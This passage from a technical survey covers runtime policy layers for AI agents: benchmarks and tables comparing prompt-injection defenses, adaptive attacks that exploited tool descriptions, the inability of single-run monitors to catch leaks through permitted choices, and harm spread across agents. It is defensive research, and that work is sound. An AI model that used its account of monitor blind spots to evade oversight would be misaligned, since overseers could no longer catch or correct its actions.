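- the version of the policy and the rules that applied
- the earlier events available to the rules, in the order the policy layer used
- any outside facts, such as a database value, a detector's confidence or a person's approval
- the decision and whether the policy layer enforced it or only logged it

AgentCore's trace data includes the exact timestamp the gateway used to order each request, which matters when calls overlap. Another field shows whether the gateway evaluated any rules about history, but AWS warns that such a rule may not have determined the decision. If a language model supplied one of the facts, the log must contain its answer, because the model might answer differently next time.

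These logs are sensitive, so the team also has to decide who may read them and when to delete them. AgentCore keeps events for only 24 hours, so a bank that may have to justify a trade months later needs its own copy.

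## Measuring what the rules stop and what they cost

Researchers estimate how many attacks a whole policy stops, and how much legitimate work it prevents, by running agents on simulated tasks with and without an attacker. Test cases can confirm that a single rule does what its author intended, but they don't measure either of these effects.

### Three measures

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, defined three measures that later studies have largely kept:

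- **Attack success rate**: the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.
- **Utility under attack**: the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task.
- **Benign utility**: the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking it.

A policy layer that denies every tool call gets a perfect attack success rate of zero, but both kinds of utility also fall to about zero. An attack success rate therefore means little without a utility figure.

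An agent can look safe because it is incompetent. In *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), attacks on undefended agents succeeded 37.8% of the time against GPT-4o and 11.9% of the time against Llama 3.3 70B. But the Llama agent completed just 10% of harmless tasks, compared with 53.3% for GPT-4o, so it probably failed at many of the attackers' tasks too.

Studies also differ in how they count runs in which the agent completes both the user's task and the attacker's, such as paying the user's bill and then sending money to the attacker. Du and colleagues count such a run as both a successful attack and a completed task, while the original AgentDojo definition of utility under attack excludes it.

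AgentDojo's scoring counts some attacks as successful if the agent attempts the attacker's calls, even when a policy layer denies them. Palumbo and colleagues therefore report a second figure for FORGE that leaves out attacks whose calls FORGE blocked completely.

### Four benchmarks

- **AgentDojo** has 97 user tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel software, and pairs each task with several attackers' goals. It began with 629 pairs, and the version in *SecOPD* (2026) has 949.
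- **ASB** comes from Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, who built ten agents and over 400 tools, some of which belong to the attacker. An attack succeeds if the agent uses the attacker's tools.
- **AgentDyn** has 60 tasks and 560 attack cases. Every task requires the agent to change its plan after reading something, and to follow some harmless instructions from outsiders, such as a request to log in before checkout.
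- **DTap** comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, who imitated more than 50 environments, including Gmail and PayPal, in 14 domains. An automated attacker searched for injections that work, and 3,876 of the 6,682 tasks are attacks.

AgentDojo and DTap determine the outcome by inspecting the simulated systems, for example by checking whether a payment went through. This is more reliable than asking a language model to grade the run, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the grader. It is also more reliable than reading the agent's reply, because Chen and colleagues found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's software kits often carried out a harmful action and then refused it in their reply.

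AgentDojo favors defenses that hold the agent to its original plan, because only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to plan as it goes, according to Li and colleagues. It can also be unfairly hard. In one case described in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injected text has replaced the bill's contents, so the agent can't complete the task under any defense.

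### RATION's comparison of 13 defenses

Du and colleagues compared RATION, their own system, with 13 other defenses. They used GPT-5.4 on DTap and GPT-4.1 on the other three benchmarks. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then benign utility, in percent:

| Defense | DTap | AgentDyn | AgentDojo | ASB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 80.7 | 53.7 / 68.3 | 62.5 / 86.0 | 46.8 / 77.8 |
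| Repeating the user's request | 32.5 / 77.7 | 46.2 / 68.3 | 48.1 / 86.1 | 45.3 / 83.8 |
| Tool Filter | 11.2 / 29.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.4 / 34.5 | 9.5 / 56.8 |
| CaMeL | 28.4 / 68.7 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 42.5 | 19.0 / 44.8 |
| Progent | 31.1 / 77.1 | 2.2 / 6.7 | 7.1 / 80.9 | 0.7 / 81.0 |
| RATION | 16.5 / 80.4 | 1.4 / 63.3 | 0.0 / 83.6 | 0.0 / 80.0 |

CaMeL and Tool Filter do no better on AgentDyn than a policy layer that denies everything. CaMeL has to plan without seeing the documents, so it cannot complete any of the tasks. Tool Filter has the same problem, because a model chooses the permitted tools from the user's request alone.

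Progent nearly eliminates attacks on ASB but barely reduces them on DTap. A likely reason is that ASB's attacks need the attacker's own tools, which a policy written for the user's task would leave out. On DTap, an attacker can often do harm with tools that the task needs, such as email.

RATION has the best balance in this comparison, although about one attack in six still succeeds on DTap. Du and colleagues set its thresholds using other tasks from the same benchmark, an advantage the other defenses did not have. The CaMeL figures are less reliable than they look, because the DTap version only approximated CaMeL's data tracking and the ASB version lacked the parts that need manual setup.

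Zhang and colleagues, who built ActGov, ran a separate comparison with newer models. With DeepSeek-v4-pro on AgentDyn, ActGov reduced attack success from 8.6% to 0.7%, but it also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 76.7% to 60.0%. Progent completed 21.7% of harmless tasks, and CaMeL again completed none. Neither group tested the other's system, so we can't tell from these studies whether RATION or ActGov is better.

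### When the lost work is worth it

The standard injections in older benchmarks now work much less often against undefended agents. Li and colleagues think this is probably because developers have trained newer models on those injections. Other attacks can still succeed. Without a defense, GPT-5.4 resisted every attack in AgentDyn, but 43.2% of the attacks in ASB and 53.3% of those in DTap's travel domain succeeded.

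If an undefended agent already resists most attacks, a defense has less harm left to prevent, but it may still block just as much legitimate work. Let $q$ be the share of sessions that someone attacks, $L$ the loss from a successful attack and $V$ the value of a completed task. If $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the attack success rates without and with the defense, and $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the benign utilities, the defense pays for itself when

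$$q\,(a_0-a_1)\,L > (1-q)\,(u_0-u_1)\,V.$$

This calculation ignores any change in utility during attacked sessions, which matters little when attacks are rare. With ActGov's results on DeepSeek-v4-pro and one attacked session in 1,000, a successful attack has to do about 2,100 times as much harm as a completed task does good for the rules to be worthwhile. A leaked merger plan easily does that much harm, but an unwanted calendar invitation doesn't. This is a reason to put the strictest rules on the few tools that can cause large losses.

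### FORGE on AgentDojo

Palumbo and colleagues tested several policies on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They ran all 97 harmless tasks and all 949 attacked pairs five times for each policy. In the runs below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results:

| Policy | Attack success rate | Excluding fully blocked attacks | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 14.1% | 83.7% |
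| Tool Filter | 3.1% | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 0.9% | 0.2% | 62.5% |
| FORGE, FIDES's information-flow policy | 0.6% | 0.3% | 33.2% |

The provenance policy checks where a call's destination came from. FIDES's policy is stricter and blocks all consequential calls once untrusted text is in the context, which lowers benign utility by another 29 percentage points and has almost no effect on attacks.

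The provenance policy also lowers the share of harmless tasks the agent completes by about 21 percentage points compared with having no policy, or about one in four of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Tool Filter lowers the share by only about ten points and stops most of the same attacks. A team that can tolerate a 3% attack success rate might reasonably prefer it.

However, Tool Filter's result depends heavily on the setup. When Palumbo and colleagues ran the defense without repeating the user's request, agents completed 72.4% of harmless tasks. Du and colleagues measured 34.5% for the same defense on the same benchmark with GPT-4.1. A team therefore can't expect to get a paper's utility figure with its own model and prompts.

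### Time and tokens

The check itself takes almost no time. With 32 agents running at once on τ²-Bench, FORGE's median decision took 0.19 milliseconds on the server and 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's software. At that speed, 100 checks would add less than a tenth of a second to a task.

Most of the delay comes after a denial, when the model has to read the reason and write another call. On AgentDojo, the provenance policy raised the median running time by about 6% and the mean by 30%, from 5.93 to 7.70 seconds. This suggests that most runs barely slowed down while a minority took much longer. In the tests with the fake compliance audit, the increase reached 104%.

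Defenses that use a model to write or update their rules also need more tokens. In DTap's telecom domain, Du and colleagues measured 1.63 million tokens without a defense, 2.17 million with RATION and 4.29 million with Progent. Tool Filter used only 0.68 million, but under attack its agents completed 16.2% of the users' tasks, compared with 80.6% without a defense, so it used about twice as many tokens per completed task.

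Du and colleagues combine these measurements into an efficiency score, which subtracts the attack success rate from utility under attack and divides the result by the number of tokens. RATION gets the highest score. But the score gives a successful attack and a completed task equal weight, and the harm from an attack rarely equals the benefit of a task. A team should look at the figures separately and weigh them using its own estimates of the losses.

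### Attackers who adapt

A weak defense can look strong on a benchmark with fixed attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that a defense against any particular attack is easy to build, so a fair test needs attackers who know the defense and change their approach when they fail.

Du and colleagues ran such a test on RATION in DTap's telecom domain. The benchmark's own attacks succeeded 6.4% of the time. Automated attackers that used knowledge of RATION and feedback from earlier attempts succeeded 12.0% or 15.7% of the time, depending on the method.

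The successful attacks mostly exploited tool descriptions, which RATION's designers had assumed an attacker couldn't change. Du and colleagues added a check that restores the trusted descriptions before each run. The attack success rate fell to 1.2% for both automated methods and to zero for the benchmark's own attacks. The test was useful mainly because it exposed a false assumption, and the resulting weakness could be fixed with ordinary code.

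Du and colleagues tuned the attacks only against RATION, then tried the same attacks on the other defenses. Those results can't show how Progent or CaMeL would do against an attacker who had studied that defense.

Real attackers can also choose among several methods. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest counting a case as a success for the attacker if any attack in a set works, which gives a higher and more realistic success rate than averaging over the attacks. After a team fixes a weakness, it should let the attackers adapt to the fix before relying on the new rate.

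### How little a small trial proves

FORGE leaked nothing in five trials with the fake compliance audit. The $3/n$ shortcut for clean logging runs is too rough for so few trials. The exact limit, at a one-sided 95% confidence level, is the leak rate at which $n$ independent trials would all be clean only 5% of the time:

$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Trials without a successful attack | Highest compatible rate |
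|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 949 | 0.3% |

Five trials without a failure aren't enough on their own to rule out a system that fails almost half the time. Ravindran and Deochake tested ToolGuardian's decisions about individual calls in 20 scenarios, and it got all 20 right. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real work, the true error rate could still be 14%.

Attacks may sometimes succeed even when the published success rate and margin of error are both zero. Du and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.0% ± 0.0 against RATION on ASB, but the usual approximation gives a margin of zero whenever no attacks succeed. The margins for the other defenses imply about 400 test cases, so the upper limit on the success rate is actually about 0.7%.

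The 949 pairs in AgentDojo also contain less information than 949 independent trials, because each user task appears in about ten of them. If $m$ is the number of pairs per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for the same task, the effective number of trials is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With a correlation of 0.2, the 949 pairs provide about as much information as 340 independent trials, so the upper limit on the failure rate after a run with no failures rises from 0.3% to about 0.9%.

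Small losses of utility are even harder to measure. RATION's benign utility on AgentDyn was five points lower than without a defense, but that is a difference of three tasks out of 60. A team would need about 1,300 independent runs with the policy and as many without it to reliably detect a drop from 70% to 65%. Running the same tasks with and without the policy and comparing the results task by task usually reduces this number.

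### Measuring one's own deployment

A team can adapt these methods to its own agent:

1. **Choose the tasks.** Take a random sample of real requests, and write down what the files, accounts and mailboxes should contain after each one. Keep some tasks away from the people who write the rules. Zhang and colleagues held back half of their attack pairs, but splitting by pair can leave the same user task in both halves, so it is better to hold back whole tasks.
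2. **Place the attacks realistically.** Put them where an outsider could write, such as incoming email or an advertisement on a web page. Li and colleagues criticize AgentDojo for hiding an injection in the main text of a harmless person's own website.
3. **Run every task in four conditions**, with and without the policy and with and without an attack. Use a copy of the real systems, and keep the model, prompt and tools the same. Decide in advance how to count a paused call. Li and colleagues told their agents never to ask for confirmation, so their utility figures don't cover policies that depend on a person's approval.
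4. **Score the effects.** Compare the mail server, database and files with the expected result, and count attempted and completed attacks separately.
5. **Attack the policy.** Give testers the rules and several rounds to get around them.
6. **Record the costs.** For each task, log the running time, tokens, pauses and reviewers' time. Report the slowest 5% of runs as well as the median.
7. **Review the denials.** Have someone who knows the work decide whether each denied call in the runs without an attack was legitimate. Review a sample of the allowed calls too, since the policy may have missed a harmful one.

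The last step is necessary because none of the three standard measures counts legitimate calls that the policy denied. An agent may still finish the task after such a denial, in which case utility stays the same but the user waits longer.

Suppose the agent proposes 5,000 calls in the runs without an attack and the policy denies 120 of them. A reviewer finds that 90 of the denied calls were legitimate, and that all the allowed calls were too. The false-denial rate is then

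$$f=\frac{90}{4{,}880+90}\approx 1.8\%.$$

Three-quarters of the denials were wrong, and even a low rate of wrong denials adds up over a long task. If the errors are independent and each legitimate call has probability $f$ of being denied, the chance of at least one wrong denial in a task with seven legitimate calls is $1-(1-f)^7$, or about 12%. Li and colleagues observed a similar effect on AgentDyn, where mistakes in Progent's permissions accumulated until it blocked almost every useful tool.

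The reviewer should sort the 90 wrong denials by the rule that caused them. If one rule caused most of them, correcting it can restore much of the lost work without weakening the other rules.

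## Harm that checks on tool calls miss

An agent can do harm through actions that the rules permit, even when the policy layer works as specified, every call passes through it, no session loses its history, and the rules match what their author meant. Palumbo and colleagues exclude such harm from FORGE's guarantee.

### False reports and faulty code

Suppose an agent is allowed to email a weekly sales report to the finance director. One week it misreads a column and reports that revenue rose by 4% when it fell by 4%. The recipient is correct, the data comes from the company's database, and the director is allowed to see it. Rules about recipients, origins and totals would therefore all allow the email.

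Code has the same problem. A security scan looks for known kinds of security flaws, so it won't flag a function that charges customers a late fee after 29 days instead of 30.

Taint labels record where data came from, which is weak evidence of whether it is true. If a policy checks only where the recipient's address came from, whoever wrote a web page can get a false claim into a message that a colleague receives from someone they trust.

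The remedy is to check the content against something the agent didn't produce. Ordinary code can recalculate the report's totals from the database, and someone other than the agent can write the tests for the late-fee function. If neither is possible, a person has to read the work. The policy layer can hold the email until a reviewer approves that exact text, but it can't ensure the reviewer reads it carefully.

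Few teams can review everything. If a person reviews a random share $s$ of the reports and always recognizes a wrong one, the average number of wrong reports that go out before the reviewer catches one is

$$\frac{1-s}{s}.$$

With a quarter of the reports reviewed, that number is three. Three wrong meeting summaries may not matter much, but three wrong dosage instructions could kill someone.

### Leaks through permitted choices

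Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, describe a scheduling assistant that may tell people when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. They compare two runs:

| | Free slots | Reason for a busy slot | Slot the assistant offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 10 and 11 | Ordinary meeting | 10 |
| Run B | 10 and 11 | Confidential interview | 11 |

Either offer is acceptable on its own, since both slots are free. But if the assistant always chooses this way, someone who knows this can infer the interview from the offer of slot 11, even though the message doesn't mention it.

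The strict definition of secrecy rules this out. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, called it noninterference: what one group of users does has no effect on what another group sees. Let $w$ be a sequence of commands, $P_G(w)$ the same sequence without the commands from group $G$, and $\mathrm{out}_u(w)$ what user $u$ sees afterwards. Then $G$ does not interfere with $u$ if

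$$\mathrm{out}_u(w)=\mathrm{out}_u(P_G(w))\quad\text{for every } w.$$

Checking this requires comparing what $u$ saw with what $u$ would have seen if $G$ had done nothing, but a monitor has access only to what $u$ saw.

Fred Schneider later generalized the point with Michael Clarkson in *Hyperproperties* (2009). They call the record of one run a trace. "No network writes after reading a file" is a trace property, because one can judge each trace by itself. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, which is a condition on the whole set of runs a system can produce. In one of their examples, a program unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Another version always outputs the secret bit. A monitor that observes a single output of 1 can't distinguish the two versions.

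Pandey and colleagues apply this to agents. Let $x$ be the request, $h$ the full calendar, $D(h)$ the part that the assistant may reveal, and $o$ the relevant content of its message. For any two runs, their rule requires

$$x=x' \;\wedge\; D(h)=D(h') \;\Rightarrow\; o=o'.$$

A single run always satisfies the rule, because a run never differs from itself. A monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must therefore allow every run, including those that leak information. This follows almost directly from the definition of a violation and applies to any such monitor, including a model judge, however capable.

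The researchers also had nine language models judge the calendar runs one action at a time. Eight approved every action in all 30 trials. The ninth blocked an action in three trials, but it also blocked one in one of 30 trials of a harmless version. All nine always blocked an obvious injected instruction to forward data. When the models saw both runs together, eight recognized the leak every time, and the ninth, Llama-4-Maverick, recognized it in 17 of 30 trials. The scenarios were short and artificial, and the published results don't include how often the models would flag a harmless pair.

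A team that accepts false alarms can still prevent such leaks, for example with a rule that blocks all outgoing messages once the assistant has read the reasons for the user's appointments. Schneider had this kind of stricter rule in mind in 2000, but here it would also block every meeting proposal. Ordinary taint tracking blocks less, but it misses leaks where the reason affects only which meeting slot the assistant proposes. Costa and colleagues' model also leaves out the timing and size of messages.

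The format of a message limits how much it can leak. If the assistant always offers exactly one of $k$ slots, the choice carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, so a choice among eight slots carries at most three. But one bit is enough to reveal whether the user has a job interview.

It is safer to give the model that writes the proposal a calendar tool that returns only free and busy times, so the reasons for the busy times can't affect the offer. Pandey and colleagues point out that this can require an extra run and loses any benefit the hidden information might have had, such as leading the model to leave a gap after a difficult meeting.

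If the model needs the reasons, the team can audit it on pairs of invented calendars that differ only in those reasons. Pandey and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found no leak in 80 episodes. Their first analysis had reported a leak because the software counted a word that happened to appear more often in one condition, but the raw outputs showed that the model offered the same slots in both. Since a model's output varies from run to run, an audit like this can show that a leak is unlikely but can't rule it out.

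### Harm spread across sessions, agents and organizations

A monitor that tracks the relevant history can stop harm that builds up over several calls. In another test from Pandey and colleagues, an agent running on the small model Qwen3-30B disclosed more of a calendar in total than the user had agreed to. This happened in 22 of 60 runs without a guard, and in 20 with a guard that compared each action with the user's purpose. It never happened with a guard that tracked the total disclosure, which also didn't block any of the harmless runs.

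This works because one guard recorded every disclosure. Suppose instead that a hospital's transport agent sends a taxi company the names of patients and their pickup times. The hospital's billing agent sends an accounting firm a list of treatments and the times they ended, without names. Anyone who obtains both lists can match the times and learn who had which treatment. Each agent followed its rules, and neither agent's monitor had both lists. Goguen and Meseguer called this the aggregation problem and explicitly left it out of their theory.

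Two things would help the hospital:

- **Shared identity.** If both agents use the same verified identifier for a patient, a rule can connect what they disclose about that patient. It also lets a budget follow a customer from one session to the next.
- **Shared state.** If both monitors write to one record, a rule can consider the first list before the second goes out.

Shared state creates a privacy risk, because a full record of both disclosures contains the combination that the hospital wants to keep secret. The hospital can reduce this risk by storing only the type of data and the recipient, which would be enough to enforce a rule such as "never release both exact pickup times and exact treatment times."

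Checking a shared record also causes delay. If each decision takes 80 milliseconds because the record is in another data center, an agent that makes 50 calls in a row waits four seconds longer. If the record handles one decision at a time to keep its totals correct, all the agents together can make at most 12.5 calls a second. When the record is unavailable, every agent has to either stop or continue without the shared history. For spending limits, the team can avoid most of the waiting by giving each agent its own share of the budget in advance. That doesn't work for the hospital's rule, which depends on what the other agent has already sent.

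Current products cover only part of this. AgentCore's history rules apply within one session, and InfoQ reports that rules for handoffs and locks between several agents are still on Dogwood's roadmap. Separate organizations may have no shared record at all, since the taxi company and the accounting firm don't need to see each other's data and have good legal reasons to withhold it. The hospital's best option is then to release less data. If it gives the accounting firm only the month of each treatment, matching the lists becomes much harder.

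### Harm from stopping halfway

A correct denial can do damage if it comes partway through a task. Suppose an agent pays a supplier a $4,000 deposit and then tries to place the order. Another agent has just used up the day's quota of orders, so the policy layer denies the call, and the company has paid a deposit without placing an order.

Databases have long had a method for such cases, called a saga, which *POLAR* (2026) credits to Garcia-Molina and Salem in 1987. A saga divides a long job into steps $T_1,\dots,T_n$ and pairs each step with a compensating action $C_i$ that reverses its effect, as a refund reverses a payment. If the job fails after step $k$, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order:

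$$T_1,\;T_2,\;\dots,\;T_k,\;C_k,\;\dots,\;C_2,\;C_1.$$

Some steps can't be fully reversed. In a travel booking from *Atomix* (2026), the flight hold is refundable, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and nobody can take back the confirmation email. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions by whether software can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit permission for the last group.

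A compensating action is also a tool call, so it can fail or break a rule. The *Five-Plane* design treats permission for an action as permission to compensate for it later, whereas *Agent libOS* requires separate authorization. Automatic permission keeps a refund budget from blocking the refund that would repair the damage. But if the permission is too broad, an attacker who can make a job fail can also trigger payments. A reasonable compromise is to approve, along with the original call, a single reversal that returns the same amount to the account it came from.

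Fixed code should also choose how to reverse an action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a language model to find the compensating tool and its inputs, because the model can make them up.

A call that returned an error may still have taken effect, so the software has to check what happened before it reverses anything. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it classified.

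It is better to discover the problem before the deposit leaves the account. The policy layer can check the whole plan in advance:

1. The agent submits all the calls it intends to make.
2. The policy layer checks each call as if the earlier ones had succeeded, and reserves what the plan needs from every budget and quota.
3. If every call passes, the harness runs the reversible steps first and the irreversible ones last.

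In the supplier example, the check would find that no orders are left for the day, so the agent would not make the payment. If one order were left, the reservation would stop another agent from taking it between the payment and the order.

*POLAR* checks a proposed sequence of calls against the current state but doesn't simulate the full state after each action, so a later step can still turn out to be impossible. *Cordon* (2026) holds back effects on the outside world while the agent works. It then checks the whole task and either releases the effects, or blocks them and undoes the local changes. *Kairos* supports holding effects because a monitor that must allow or refuse each one immediately will block some legitimate work or let some attacks through. The monitor also has to tell the agent when it refuses a held effect, such as a payment. Otherwise, the agent will continue as if the payment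 had gone through.

Many tasks can't be fully planned in advance because the agent needs the result of one step to write the next. Conditions can also change after the check, for instance if the agent reads a confidential file partway through. A firm prohibition should still apply then, even if it leaves a job unfinished. The team therefore also needs compensating actions and a person to receive the unfinished jobs that software can't repair.

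### The objection that such controls give false assurance

Because a policy layer leaves so much harm unprevented, it might make an organization less safe by making it feel protected. If the layer prevents 80% of the expected harm per task and the company responds by giving the agent ten times as many tasks, the total expected harm doubles. Something similar may have happened on a small scale in Yan's experiment, where people who had written their own permission rules approved more of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

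A team can also credit the enforcement layer with safety that comes from the model. Pandey and colleagues make this point about their audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model didn't leak, but none of the monitors in use would have caught a leak, and the next model might behave differently.

Despite this objection, a policy layer is worth using, though it should be described accurately. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that their confidentiality rule doesn't prevent prompt injection. It limits the effect of an attack, because the agent still can't send data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. That limit is valuable even if the attacker fools the model completely. *PACE* (2026), which describes another policy layer, compares that layer's protection with noninterference and explains how far short it falls.

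A company can do the same in plain language. For a refund agent, the statement might read, "This agent can refund at most $500 a day, and only to the card that paid. Nothing checks whether a customer deserves the refund or whether the agent's messages are true." Anyone can calculate from this that the agent could wrongly refund up to $182,500 a year. If the company can't accept that loss, it needs a lower cap or regular refund reviews, whatever the agent's record.
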